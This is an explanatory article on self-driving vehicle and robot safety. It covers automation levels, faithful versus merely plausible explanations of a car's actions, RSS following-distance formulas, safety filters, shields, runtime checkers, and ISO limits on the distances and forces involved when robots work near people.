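# Preventing harm and explaining actions in self-driving vehicles and robots

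## What is an explanation of a machine's action, and who needs one?

A self-driving vehicle or an autonomous robot senses its surroundings, chooses an action and carries it out without a person directing each movement. Because these machines can injure people, their makers build in protections such as limits on what the machine may do, fallback behaviour if a part fails, and rules for choosing between actions. Many of the machines now also display reasons for what they do, as a light, a symbol or a plain sentence. An explanation of an action is an account of what caused it. The displayed reason may not describe the actual cause, and the person reading it usually has no way to check.

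Suppose a car slows as it nears a crossing and shows the message "slowing for a pedestrian". A passenger can see the pedestrian and feel the car slow, and will probably believe the message. Judging whether that belief is sound requires some knowledge of how the car uses sensor data to control its brakes.

### From sensors to brakes

The usual vocabulary comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). It defines an automated driving system as the hardware and software that can together do the whole driving task on a sustained basis. The task covers steering, controlling speed, watching the road and responding to what happens there, planning manoeuvres, and signalling to others, but not choosing the destination.

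Engineers have conventionally built such a system as a chain of separate programs. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Autonomous Driving* (Atakishiyev, Salameh and colleagues, 2021) divides the chain into perception, localization, planning and control. Perception combines data from cameras, radar, ultrasonic sensors and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) to find the road surface and the objects on it. Localization works out where the car is, mostly by satellite positioning. Planning chooses the route and decides how the car behaves around other road users. The second task requires predicting where each person or vehicle will be a few seconds later. The planner outputs a trajectory, which is the car's path over the next few seconds, given as positions at set times. Control then works the steering, accelerator and brakes to follow it.

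At the crossing, perception labels part of the scene as a pedestrian, prediction forecasts that she will step off the kerb in two seconds, the planner picks a slower trajectory, and the controller brakes. Engineers can record the values passed from each stage to the next. If the car had slowed for a litter bin, they could find the wrong label in the perception output.

The alternative to a modular chain is one neural network for the whole job. Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel (2024) compare the two designs in *Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*. In a modular chain, engineers can trace an error to the module where it began, but errors also accumulate as they pass from one module to the next. An end-to-end network learns the mapping from sensor input to driving commands as a single task, though some versions output a trajectory that an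 ordinary controller turns into commands. Training adjusts every part of the network toward the final output, so no part of it necessarily corresponds to the word "pedestrian". According to Atakishiyev and colleagues, the automotive community generally regards this as a trade-off between safety and explainability. This view is about designs in general, and the size of the trade-off in a particular car has to be tested.

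Some newer designs fall between the two. They keep separate modules but train them together, with planning as the shared goal. Engineers can still read out a pedestrian label from such a system, though the label may be only part of what reaches the planner. A vision-language-action model is a single network that takes in camera images and text and produces both text and actions. The same network produces both the braking and the sentence about the pedestrian, but these may be separate outputs, with neither leading to the other.

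Robots have much the same parts as self-driving vehicles, but the hardware that carries out the motion differs. A delivery robot turns wheels and an industrial arm moves joints, but in both, a planner uses sensor data to choose the next motion.

### Who has to watch the road

SAE International sorts driving automation into six levels, numbered 0 to 5, which determine who must watch the road. At Levels 0 to 2 the human driver must watch it, even while the car steers and brakes. SAE's chart, reprinted in the magazine Autonomous Vehicle Engineering (2021), describes these drivers as driving "even if your feet are off the pedals". At Level 3 the system watches the road, and a person stays ready to take over on request. SAE compares this readiness to noticing a fire alarm, which people can do without watching it. The system keeps driving for at least several seconds after the request. At Levels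 4 and 5 the system watches the road and handles its own failures, so everyone on board is a passenger. A Level 4 system does this only under set conditions, such as in one part of a city in daylight.

The levels describe the roles a design assigns, and SAE International calls them technical rather than legal. A driver who ignores the road at Level 1 still has the role of driver. The manufacturer decides the level, and nobody can identify it by observing the car, so the pedestrian cannot tell whether a person behind the windscreen is supposed to be watching her.

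When a trip cannot or should not continue, a person or the driving system must bring the car to a minimal risk condition, which SAE International defines as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash. This may mean stopping in the lane or pulling onto the shoulder. At Levels 4 and 5, the system must be able to do this by itself. The January 2026 draft of the California Department of Motor Vehicles' *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) adopts nearly the same wording in place of an older phrase, "low-risk operating condition", which did not require the vehicle to stop. A May 2026 draft amendment to the United Nations rules, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, uses another variant, "mitigated risk condition".

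A driverless car may also get help from a person elsewhere. In remote assistance, that person gives information or advice while the car keeps doing all the driving. In one of SAE International's examples, a car stops for an object in its lane, and a remote assistant looks through the car's cameras, sees that the object is an empty bag and tells the car to proceed. In remote driving, the person steers, brakes or accelerates in real time. This difference matters for explanations because a remote driver has to follow the traffic from moment to moment, while a remote assistant has to understand why the car asked for help.

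### Three claims in one message

The message "Slowing for a pedestrian" contains three claims: a pedestrian is there, the car is slowing, and the pedestrian is the reason. Someone can check the first claim by looking at the street through the windscreen or on camera footage afterwards. The car's list of detected objects can't confirm it, because a mistaken detection would be on that list too. The second claim is the easiest to check, since the speed record shows whether the car slowed.

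To check whether a car slowed because of a pedestrian, it isn't enough to watch the car. One has to find out what it would have done with no pedestrian there and everything else the same. A counterfactual test does this by changing one thing and observing whether the action changes. For example, an engineer might erase the pedestrian from the recorded images, run the software on them again and see whether it still commands the car to slow.

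A message such as "slowing for a pedestrian" can be convincing but wrong in several ways. The perception system may mistake a cardboard figure outside a shop for a person, so the car slows because of the detection even though no pedestrian is there. A network may output the word "slowing" while its planned trajectory keeps a steady speed. Or the pedestrian and the slowing may both be real, but the car is braking for a queue of traffic beyond the crossing. The passenger then has no reason to doubt the message, and the mistake may stay hidden until a pedestrian steps out on a day with no queue.

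Causes can also overlap. Suppose the pedestrian is on the crossing and the light above it is red. If either is enough to slow the car, erasing only the pedestrian would change nothing, but that wouldn't show that the software ignores pedestrians. The tester would also have to erase only the red light, to see how the car responds to each on its own.

### Log, explanation and justification

A log records what happened, such as the speed at each moment, the objects detected, and when the brakes came on. An explanation identifies which parts of that history caused the action. Atakishiyev and colleagues describe explanations, from a philosophical perspective, as information about the causal history of an action. A justification gives the reasons the action was right, for instance that traffic law requires drivers to give way at the crossing.

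People easily confuse explanations, justifications and logs in conversation, and with machines this can mislead. If a car brakes for a queue of traffic but is said to have braked for a pedestrian, the explanation is false, even though giving way to the pedestrian was right and so justifies the braking. If a car brakes hard on an empty road because its software mistook a shadow for a person, that explanation is true but doesn't justify the braking. A log may show that the car detected a pedestrian and applied the brakes half a second later, without showing whether the detection caused the braking.

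Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *IEEE P7001*, a paper on a draft standard for the transparency of autonomous systems, come close to this distinction when they discuss accidents. They write that investigators need details of the events leading up to and during the accident and, "ideally", of the machine's internal decision-making beforehand. They also concede that transparency may be very hard to design into systems built on neural networks. The draft standard defines transparency as a transfer of information that is honest, relevant to the causes of the action and in a form the recipient can use. By that definition, a car that cited a traffic rule when asked why it braked would be transparent only if the rule had played a part in the braking.

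### Faithful and plausible

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), a paper on natural language processing, calls an explanation plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it accurately reflects the reasoning that led to the model's output. An explanation can have either property without the other. The paper gives the example of an added component trained on human-written explanations, whose text is plausible but not guaranteed to be faithful. Such a component learns what people tend to say about a decision. If trained on drivers' comments, it would write "slowing for a pedestrian" whenever a car slows near a pedestrian, even if the planner had responded to something else.

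Jacovi and Goldberg argue that confusing plausibility with faithfulness is dangerous. They imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's real reasoning. When there are legal consequences, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind, because a vague or clumsy one would at least have put the judge on guard.

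They also hold that people cannot judge faithfulness by reading an explanation, since anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Better decisions by users do not show that an explanation is faithful either. In their hypothetical example, software highlights random content words in a text when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users learn to distrust answers that come with highlighted punctuation and make better decisions, although the highlighting is unrelated to how the software reached its answer. Similarly, if a car's messages turned garbled whenever its planner was close to failing, drivers could take over at the right moments even if the reasons on the screen were false.

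The paper, an opinion piece on language software, argues that any explanation simplifies and so loses information, and that a strictly faithful one will probably never be found. It proposes asking how faithful an explanation is for particular tasks and inputs, rather than requiring perfection. A car's stated reasons might be dependable at marked crossings in daylight and much less so on a wet motorway, and a driver could use them if somebody had measured when they are dependable.

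### Who needs an explanation, and how long they have

Omeiza and colleagues (2021), in *Explanations in Autonomous Driving*, divide the people who need explanations into three groups: users and society at large, technical staff, and regulatory bodies, including insurers. They write that lay users may be content with an explanation that requires little background knowledge, whereas engineers want fine technical detail. The groups differ in how much time they have at least as much as in expertise.

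A supervising driver has the least time to use an explanation. At Level 2, the driver must be ready to take over the whole task immediately. At Level 3, the system allows at least several seconds, and Atakishiyev and colleagues say a takeover usually takes a few seconds. A driver can't read and assess a paragraph in that time. Drivers benefit most from learning what the car has missed. For example, a driver who sees two people at the crossing and reads "slowing for a pedestrian" may want to know whether the car has detected the second person.

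The pedestrian is also in a hurry, and she needs to know whether the car will stop before she needs to know why. *Incorporating Explanations into Human-Machine Interfaces for Trust and Situation Awareness* (2024) describes how a car could communicate with people outside it through signals of intent, or through spoken and written language. It adds that traffic police may ask for an account of the car's movements during a compliance check, and that emergency crews need to know how the car will behave while they work around it.

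A passenger doesn't have to drive and has the rest of the ride to consider an explanation. Winfield and colleagues think explanations should build a user's confidence and also calibrate it to what the machine can do. A care robot's user might ask "why did you do that?" or the harder question of what the robot would do if the user fell down. An unfaithful answer does the passenger no harm at the crossing itself, but it leads the passenger to rely on behaviour that the car may not have.

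Remote staff are harder to classify because they help operate the vehicle from outside it. *Advancing Explainable Autonomous Vehicle Systems* (2024) groups remote operators with pedestrians and other drivers as people outside the vehicle. A remote driver is under the same time pressure as a driver in the seat. A remote assistant may have longer, at least when the car has already stopped, as in the example of the empty bag, though a stopped car can block a lane. The assistant needs to know what the car could not resolve, and depends on what the car transmits to find out.

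Engineers can spend days on a single braking event, rerunning the software and changing one input at a time. They need faithful explanations, because a repair based on a plausible but false one would leave the fault in place. Investigators may have months, and they need faithful explanations just as much because their findings can go to lawyers and expert witnesses. Winfield and colleagues consider an equivalent of the aircraft flight data recorder essential in autonomous systems for this reason. Investigators cannot return to the crossing as it was, so their explanation depends on what the car stored and whether the company kept the software version the car was running.

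## How is a self-driving car kept from taking a dangerous action?

A self-driving car's planner can propose a dangerous trajectory if it learned from driving examples that included nothing like the current scene, or if its code contains a mistake. Developers therefore add rules that limit what the planner may do, and checks that run before the car follows a proposed trajectory. Several of these rules and checks are simple enough to allow mathematical proofs of what follows from them, which is rarely possible for a large neural network.

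Proof matters because road testing alone can't settle whether a self-driving car is safe. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) puts the chance of a fatal accident under a human driver at about one in a million per hour. Confirming that a self-driving car matches this would take more than a million hours, or 30 million miles at an average of 30 miles per hour. Even a million hours without a fatal accident would be weak evidence, since a car that averages one per million hours has about a 37% chance of going that long without one. To show that a car is a thousand times safer than a human driver, a company would need to drive it about 30 billion miles, and would have to start again after any change to the planning software.

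### A following distance with a proof

The three researchers, who worked at the driver-assistance company Mobileye, call their alternative Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS. They promise that the car won't cause a crash, but not that it will never be in one, since a car with traffic on every side can do nothing if a neighbour swerves into it. They derive five rules from the duty of care in tort law, which obliges people to take reasonable care when their acts could harm others. The car must not hit the car in front, cut in recklessly, or take a right of way that others haven't given. It must also be careful where visibility is limited, and avoid a crash whenever it can do so without causing another.

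For the car in front, the rule becomes a formula for the shortest gap from which the rear car can always stop in time:

d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + ρ·a)² / (2·b_min) − v_f² / (2·b_max)

If the result is negative, the minimum gap is zero.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| v_r | speed of the rear car | 20 m/s |
| v_f | speed of the front car | 20 m/s |
| ρ | response time before the rear car brakes | 0.5 s |
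| a | hardest acceleration of the rear car during the response time | 3 m/s² |
| b_min | least braking the rear car applies afterwards | 4 m/s² |
| b_max | hardest braking assumed of the front car | 8 m/s² |

The formula covers an unlucky case in which the front car brakes at b_max and the rear car keeps accelerating until the response time is over, then brakes only at b_min. At 20 m/s (72 km/h), the rear car travels 10.4 m during the half-second response time, including 0.4 m from accelerating. It then needs another 57.8 m to stop from 21.5 m/s, while the front car stops in 25 m. The rear car therefore needs a gap of about 43 m, slightly more than the 40 m that a human driver would leave under the two-second rule.

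RSS also fixes what the rear car must do when the gap becomes too short. During the response time, it may do anything except accelerate harder than a. After that, it must brake at b_min or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. If it has stopped, it must stay stopped while the gap is too short. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that the rear car never hits the front one, because every dangerous episode begins at a safe distance and ends without a collision. When several cars are nearby, the software calculates how much its own car may accelerate with respect to each of them and applies the lowest value.

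*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) reports a formal version of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) in KeYmaera X, a program that checks proofs about moving systems. It also reports a proof that cars following the RSS rules for motion along their direction of travel do not collide. The proof does not establish whether real cars brake and respond as it assumes.

### Who chooses the numbers

If engineers raise b_min from 4 to 6 m/s², the minimum gap falls from about 43 m to about 24 m. The other parameters matter too:

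| Change from the example | Minimum gap |
|---|---|
| none | 43 m |
| rear car brakes at 6 m/s² | 24 m |
| response time of 1 second | 63 m |
| front car may brake at 10 m/s² | 48 m |
| front car may stop instantly | 68 m |

A company could cut its cars' following distance from 43 m to 24 m and still truthfully say that they obey RSS, because the proof holds at either distance. However, the proof for 24 m assumes that the car can brake harder. If a wet road limited the braking of a car following at 24 m to 4 m/s², then in the unlucky sequence above it would hit the stopped car in front at about 12 m/s (45 km/h).

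The value for the front car's maximum braking, b_max, is even harder to justify, because the rear car cannot know how good another car's brakes are. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that if the front car brakes harder than b_max, the proof fails and there may be a crash. Engineers could prevent this by setting b_max very high, but the car would then treat all moving traffic as if it were standing still. They conclude that regulators should set the values, because the values define what any driver may assume about the others.

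Some rules do contain such numbers. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) attributes these values to UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping: a reaction time of 0.75 seconds, braking of 4 m/s² for comfort and 6 m/s² at most, and braking of 7 m/s² for the other vehicle. The values belong to a different safety model, but in the RSS formula, with the same acceleration as before, they would give a gap of about 49 m at comfortable braking and 29 m at maximum braking. Even with official values, the gap varies widely depending on how hard somebody decides the car should plan to brake.

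Fixed numbers also don't change with the weather. *VLM-CASE* (2026) proposes a version of RSS in which the assumed braking can't exceed the road's friction coefficient times gravity, so a coefficient of 0.3 would cap it at 2.9 m/s². When the view ahead is poor, the method adds a margin that grows with speed. But the distance now depends on the reported surface condition, so it will be wrong if the report is wrong about ice.

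The engineering association IEEE has tried to standardize the assumptions without choosing one safety model. Its standard 2846, published in April 2022, gives a minimum set of assumptions about the reasonably foreseeable behaviour of other road users, which developers must consider in a number of common scenarios. According to IEEE's *Overview of P2846* (2022), the assumptions concern the motion of road users, including pedestrians and cyclists as well as vehicles. For the pedestrian at the crossing, one assumption might be the fastest she could step out. A later recommended practice, IEEE 3321-2024, describes ways to find and validate the values.

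Compliance with the standard is not evidence that a car is safe. IEEE's working group on behavioral safety says the standard doesn't cover perception and prediction errors or guarantee the safety of the whole system in all scenarios. An outsider can use the standard as a list of questions to ask a company, such as how hard it assumes the car in front can brake.

### Safety filters

RSS describes a safe distance and a required response. A safety filter can enforce such a limit continuously. It passes, changes or replaces the planner's proposed action so that the car stays within a defined safe set.

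Many filters use a control barrier function, which is a number h calculated from the car's current state. It is zero or positive inside the safe set and negative outside it. The filter allows only actions that satisfy

dh/dt + α·h ≥ 0

where dh/dt is the rate at which h is changing and α is a positive constant that engineers choose. When h is large, it may fall quickly. As it approaches zero the permitted rate of fall shrinks, and at zero it may not fall at all. A car that starts in the safe set therefore stays there, provided an action that meets the condition is always available.

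*Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (Ames, Xu and colleagues, 2016) applies this to adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed but slows for traffic. Here h is the gap to the car in front minus the car's speed times a chosen time headway. For example, suppose the headway is 1.5 seconds, α is 0.2 per second, and the car is doing 20 m/s, 40 m behind a car holding a steady 15 m/s. Then h = 40 − 1.5 × 20 = 10.

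The gap is shrinking by 5 m every second. If u is the car's acceleration, dh/dt = −5 − 1.5·u, and the condition becomes

−5 − 1.5·u + 0.2 × 10 ≥ 0, so u ≤ −2.

The car must brake at 2 m/s² or harder. If the planner proposes holding the car's speed, the filter substitutes braking at 2 m/s², the smallest sufficient change. If the planner proposes braking at 3 m/s², the filter does not change the proposal. At the same speeds, the car could hold its speed if the gap were 55 m, but would have to brake at 3.3 m/s² if it were 30 m.

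Ames and colleagues make the safe distance a hard constraint and the desired speed a soft one, which the software may give up when the two conflict. In their simulation, a car with a target speed of 22 m/s started 150 m behind a car travelling at 10 m/s. It reached its target speed while the safe distance allowed, then slowed to the speed of the car ahead. It also accelerated and braked beyond typical comfort limits, because this first version of the software did not limit the force it could request.

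A real car can only brake so hard, which can leave the filter with no permitted action even when a crash is avoidable. If the gap is still 40 m but the car in front is stationary, h is still 10, and the condition now requires braking at 12 m/s², more than ordinary tyres can deliver. Yet a car travelling at 20 m/s can stop within 40 m by braking at only 5 m/s². Ames and colleagues deal with this by using a more elaborate barrier that includes the braking limit, so that the car starts to slow while it can still brake hard enough.

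Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026) study the same difficulty in general form in *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems*. They calculate the states in which some action meets both the safety condition and the limits of the machinery. Their method covers linear systems, and a car near the limit of its tyres' grip doesn't behave linearly.

The choice of h also determines whether the filter can work. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) explains that the rate of change of h must depend directly on the control input. If h were the gap alone, its rate of change would be the difference between the two speeds. Braking doesn't change that difference instantly, so the condition wouldn't determine how hard to brake. Including the car's own speed in h solves this. For cases where the rate of change doesn't depend directly on the control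 input, the paper points to extended versions called high-order control barrier functions.

### What the filter's record explains

When a filter replaces "hold speed" with "brake at 2 m/s²", the software can store the proposed action, the action taken and the constraint that forced the change. This record accurately describes why the action changed. An engineer can confirm with the arithmetic above that the filter would have allowed the proposed action without the headway constraint. The record comes from the calculation that changed the action, unlike a sentence from a network trained on drivers' comments.

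The filter's record doesn't explain why the planner proposed to hold 20 m/s behind a slower car. The planner may have missed the car or may have been about to change lanes, and an engineer needs to know which before repairing the fault. When the planner proposes enough braking, the filter does nothing and has no constraint to report, so a car with a good planner would brake for most pedestrians without its filter recording a reason. The record also carries over any perception errors.

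According to *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (2026), a literature review, the important limitation of a filter is that the action, the state and the constraints must all be expressed in terms it can evaluate. For example, a filter can enforce a gap in metres, but it can't account for a pedestrian's hesitation unless an engineer has found a way to measure it. It also can't check the explanation on the passenger's screen, so a separate monitor is needed to compare that explanation with the trajectory.

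### Shields

A shield does much the same job as a filter, but engineers usually compute it in advance for a simplified model of the world with a finite number of states. *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2026) describes the usual method as a game in which the controller chooses an action and the environment responds with one of the possible outcomes.

Working backwards from crashes, the program marks every crash as a losing state. It then marks as losing each state in which every available action could lead to a losing state, and repeats this step until it finds no more. On the road, the shield permits any action that can't lead to a losing state. It interferes as little as possible, in that it blocks an action only when allowing it would make safety impossible to guarantee.

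The states must include more than the car's position, because a car one metre from a wall is safe if it is parked but not if it is moving fast. Suppose a car moved three squares in its last step and can lower its speed by only one square per step. Even if it brakes as hard as it can, it will move two squares and then one before stopping, so it needs three free squares ahead. If it has only two, it can't avoid a crash and is already in a losing state. Cano and colleagues prove that a shield must store one past position to enforce a rule about speed, two for acceleration and three for jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes). Storing more would also work but takes more computing time. For a jerk rule on a road with 100 positions, storing a fourth position raises the maximum number of combinations from one million to 100 million.

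Sensor data also arrives late. At 20 m/s, a car moves 2 m during a delay of a tenth of a second. The doctoral thesis *Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025) extends shields to tolerate delayed observations and applies shields to simulated cars to prevent collisions with other road users. To be safe under delay, a shield must block any action that would be dangerous from any state the car could have reached since the measurement, so longer delays leave the planner with fewer choices.

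### A simple checker beside a complex planner

Filters and shields follow a more general design in which a complex component drives and a simpler one can overrule it. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) traces this design to the Simplex architecture, where a high-performance controller runs the machine and a verified baseline controller takes over when safety conditions are threatened. Engineers then have to verify the baseline controller and the switching rule, which are much smaller than the planner.

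Limiting a neural network's output is attractive for cars that use one network for the whole driving task, because engineers may not be able to verify the network from the inside. Marco Pavone, who leads autonomous-vehicle research at NVIDIA, has said that these end-to-end systems rule out traditional design and verification part by part. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such systems, still lists safety assurance at run time among the open challenges.

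The checker has to be simple enough to verify but detailed enough to recognize danger, and these aims conflict. A checker that only looks for imminent collisions will pass a trajectory that runs a red light on an empty road. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* similarly criticizes earlier work for focusing on collisions, road boundaries and whether the next manoeuvre is possible. A command can pass all these checks and still leave the vehicle unable to finish its task or avoid a restricted area.

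### When the car has to stop

The simplest baseline behaviour is to stop, which for a driverless car means reaching the minimal risk condition by itself. The car must therefore avoid positions from which it can't stop safely. In one method, the planner proposes the next half second of driving, and the checker adds full braking to the end and tests the whole path against the places where other road users could be. If the path is clear, the car drives that half second. Otherwise, it carries out the braking manoeuvre that passed the test half a second earlier.

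*Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reviews barrier functions built on the same idea. They use a predefined backup policy to compute a safe set, the states from which the car can still recover, and keep the car within it. Under the stated assumptions, the filter then always has at least one permitted action, which avoids the impasse with the stationary car above. According to the review, the safe set can also change abruptly when the system switches modes. For example, if a brake circuit failed, a gap that had been long enough might become too short.

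Stopping can be dangerous too. Suppose a car stops in its lane on a motorway just beyond a bend. A driver approaching from behind at 30 m/s who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 m/s² needs 120 m to stop. If the bend hides the stopped car until it is 80 m away, the driver will hit it at about 22 m/s (79 km/h). Under RSS, the driver behind would probably be responsible, for going too fast where visibility was limited. A car can therefore keep within its formal guarantee and still create the conditions for a serious crash.

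A stopped car can also block a fire engine, or come to rest on a railway crossing or in a tunnel filling with smoke. In such places it would often be safer to continue slowly to the next exit or lay-by. But the fault that forces the stop may also rule out the better stopping places. To pull onto the shoulder, for example, a car must check the strip of road it will cross, and it may not be able to if it has lost its side cameras. Braking in the lane requires less information, so it is easier to guarantee, even where it is the worse choice.

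A fallback that can only brake can't prevent a crash when it is too late to stop but the car could still swerve. Mobileye's *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* gives the example of an object that suddenly appears in the car's path. The paper requires the car to steer into the next lane if this avoids the crash without causing another, even if it breaks a rule about lane lines.

### When the check fails along with the planner

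All these guarantees apply to the world as the software represents it. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) formally describes a controller that acts on an observation that perception produces from sensor signals, not on the true state. In the barrier example, suppose perception reports the gap as 40 m when it is really 34 m. The filter calculates h as 10 and accepts braking at 2 m/s². The true h is 4, at which the condition requires braking at 2.8 m/s². If perception misses the car in front altogether, the filter has no gap to calculate and will pass any speed the planner proposes.

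The method in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* adjusts the observation while the car is driving, before the controller uses it. It relies on experts to name the main environmental factors to correct for. If they omitted low sun, for instance, the method would not be designed to correct the errors that low sun causes.

A filter is most likely to fail when it gets its information from the same source as the planner. If mud on a camera hides a pedestrian, a planner that uses the image will drive on, and a filter that uses the same image won't stop the car. Having two components then gives no protection, even if different teams wrote them and one has a mathematical proof. In *Towards Safe World Models*, a review of systems that predict the consequences of their own actions, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also warn that when one model combines prediction and action, shared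 representations and data can make the parts fail together.

Using separate sensors makes a car less likely to miss an object. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call for at least two independent subsystems to detect any object. They claim that their way of combining sensors would let a company validate perception with about 100,000 hours of recorded driving, compared with a billion hours for a direct test of the same safety target. The benefit depends heavily on the subsystems failing independently. If each of two subsystems misses one object in 10,000 and the misses are unrelated, both will miss the same object once in 100 million objects. If half of each subsystem's misses come from a shared cause, such as fog, both will miss the same object at least once in 20,000 objects.

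A safety guarantee can also stop holding. Some researchers train a neural network to serve as the barrier function, because writing one by hand for a complicated system is difficult. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that such a barrier may stop being valid when the machine behaves differently from how it did in training. The paper's barrier is a number that should not rise on average while the machine is operating. A monitor keeps a score that starts at 1, grows whenever the number rises, and otherwise falls or stays level. The alarm goes off when the score reaches 20, which limits the false-alarm rate to at most 5% per run.

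In a test on a vision-language-action model, Cao and colleagues connected the alarm to a preset intervention, which reduced the number of unsafe runs and added 0.43 milliseconds per step. The 5% limit applies to alarms about a barrier that is still valid. It does not limit how many invalid barriers the monitor will miss. Cao and colleagues stress that an alarm means the barrier has lost its statistical support, not that a crash is coming.

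### What developers disclose

Mobileye publishes on its website the RSS formula for the minimum gap its cars are meant to keep. The company says that when the gap is shorter than this, the car brakes until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. An outsider who knew the response time and the acceleration and braking values could use a recording of the speeds and the gap to calculate whether a car had followed the rule.

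NVIDIA supplies computers and software for self-driving cars. Its *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Safety* describes Halos, a safety system that pairs the company's Alpamayo driving model with "independent safety checks". The page doesn't explain what the checks examine or how they are independent. They might use a separate computer, separate code or separate sensors, but only separate sensors would help with the muddy camera.

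A June 2026 NVIDIA post on its Halos software, which SelfDrivingCars360 reprinted, describes guardrails made of deterministic, rule-based functions designed to operate within defined bounds, including automatic emergency braking, collision warning, lane departure warning and blind-spot monitoring. Emergency braking can stop a car regardless of the planner's output. The warnings are useful to a supervising driver, but in a car with nobody driving, they have no effect unless the software acts on them.

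The trade publication Converge Digest reports that NVIDIA pairs an end-to-end driving system with a classical safety system that runs in parallel, which is close to the Simplex arrangement. It also reports that NVIDIA doesn't intend carmakers to install the Alpamayo models directly, but offers them as large "teacher" models from which developers derive versions for production cars. A filter that works well with Alpamayo therefore won't necessarily work as well in a car on the road, which may run a smaller model that makes different mistakes.

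## How are robots kept from hurting the people around them?

Factories have traditionally put industrial robots behind fences, because a fast arm can kill a person who steps within its reach. A fence protects people whatever the robot's planner does, but it also prevents them from working with the robot on tasks such as holding a part while the robot fastens it. A company that removes the fence must instead limit how close a moving robot may come to a person or how hard it may hit one.

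The main rules are in ISO 10218, the International Organization for Standardization's safety standard for industrial robots, which was revised in 2025. Part 1 covers the robot, and Part 2 covers the complete installation, including the tool, the workpiece and the program. BSI's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025) is the British edition of Part 2. It includes most of ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for robots that work alongside people, but drops the term "collaborative robot". The standard applies "collaborative" only to applications, because the danger depends on the job as well as the robot. For example, a robot handling a small, hot metal bolt is more dangerous than one handling a large box of paper tissues.

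The installer has to assess the risks of each application. Part 2 applies only in workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, and it assumes that the people near the robot are working adults. It does not cover robots used in homes, in healthcare or to serve the public. Evidence that an arm is safe in a car plant is therefore weak evidence that it is safe in a kitchen with a toddler.

### Keeping a distance

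Speed and separation monitoring allows a robot to keep moving near people as long as it could stop before reaching them. Sensors such as laser scanners measure the gap to the nearest person, and the robot must slow down or stop before the gap falls below

S = v_h·(T_r + T_s) + v_r·T_r + d + C + Z

Here v_h and v_r are the speeds at which the person and the robot approach each other. T_r is the time the system takes to react, T_s is the time the robot then takes to stop, and d is the distance it covers while stopping. C allows for a hand or arm that reaches past the edge of the monitored area before the sensor responds, and Z allows for errors in the measured positions.

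Suppose a person walks toward the robot at 1.6 m/s while the robot moves toward the person at 1 m/s. The system reacts in 0.1 seconds, the robot brakes evenly to a stop in another 0.3 seconds, and the allowances add up to 0.3 m.

| Part of the distance | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Person walking until the robot has stopped | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) | 0.64 m |
| Robot moving before it starts to brake | 1 × 0.1 | 0.10 m |
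| Robot braking | ½ × 1 × 0.3 | 0.15 m |
| Allowances | | 0.30 m |
| Total | | 1.19 m |

More than half of this distance of about 1.2 m comes from the person's walking. A robot has to allow for a person who keeps walking toward it, whereas the following-distance formula for cars subtracts the front car's stopping distance.

Halving the robot's speed, with the same braking force, reduces the required distance to about 0.8 m, so the robot can keep moving at a lower speed as someone approaches. A reaction time of 0.5 seconds would raise the distance to 2.2 m. If the person were running at 3 m/s instead of walking, the distance would need to be about 1.8 m, and a robot set up for 1.2 m would still be moving when they met.

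An inspector who measures the robot's reaction and stopping times can repeat the calculation without knowing how its planner works. The result shows only whether the robot will stop before someone reaches it, and it holds only if the sensors detect that person.

### Limiting the force of a collision

A person and a robot can't stay 1.2 m apart when they handle the same part. Power and force limiting allows them to touch but keeps the force of contact below set thresholds. Engineers do this with light arms, rounded or padded surfaces, limits on speed and motor torque, and sensors that stop the arm when it meets unexpected resistance.

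The thresholds differ by body part and type of contact. In quasi-static contact, the robot traps a body part, such as a hand, against something fixed. In transient contact, it strikes a body part that can move away, so the force is brief and the thresholds are generally higher.

The pressure limits in ISO/TS 15066 came from a study at the University of Mainz. Researchers there pressed a probe against 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults and recorded the pressure at which each person began to feel pain. The limits are therefore meant to keep contact near or below the point where pain starts, which is generally well below the point of injury. They are a less reliable guide for children or frail people, who were not in the study.

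A simple model shows how a force limit becomes a speed limit. If the person's body acts as a mass behind a spring, the peak force in a transient collision is

F = v·√(μ·k)

where v is the speed of impact, k is the stiffness of the body part, and μ combines the moving masses of the robot and the person (their product divided by their sum). Take an arm with a moving mass of 10 kg, a body mass of 40 kg and a stiffness of 25,000 newtons per metre at the chest. Then μ is 8 kg, and an impact at 0.5 m/s produces a peak force of about 224 newtons. If the limit is 280 newtons, the arm may move at up to about 0.63 m/s. If it picks up a 10 kg part, it has to slow to about 0.48 m/s.

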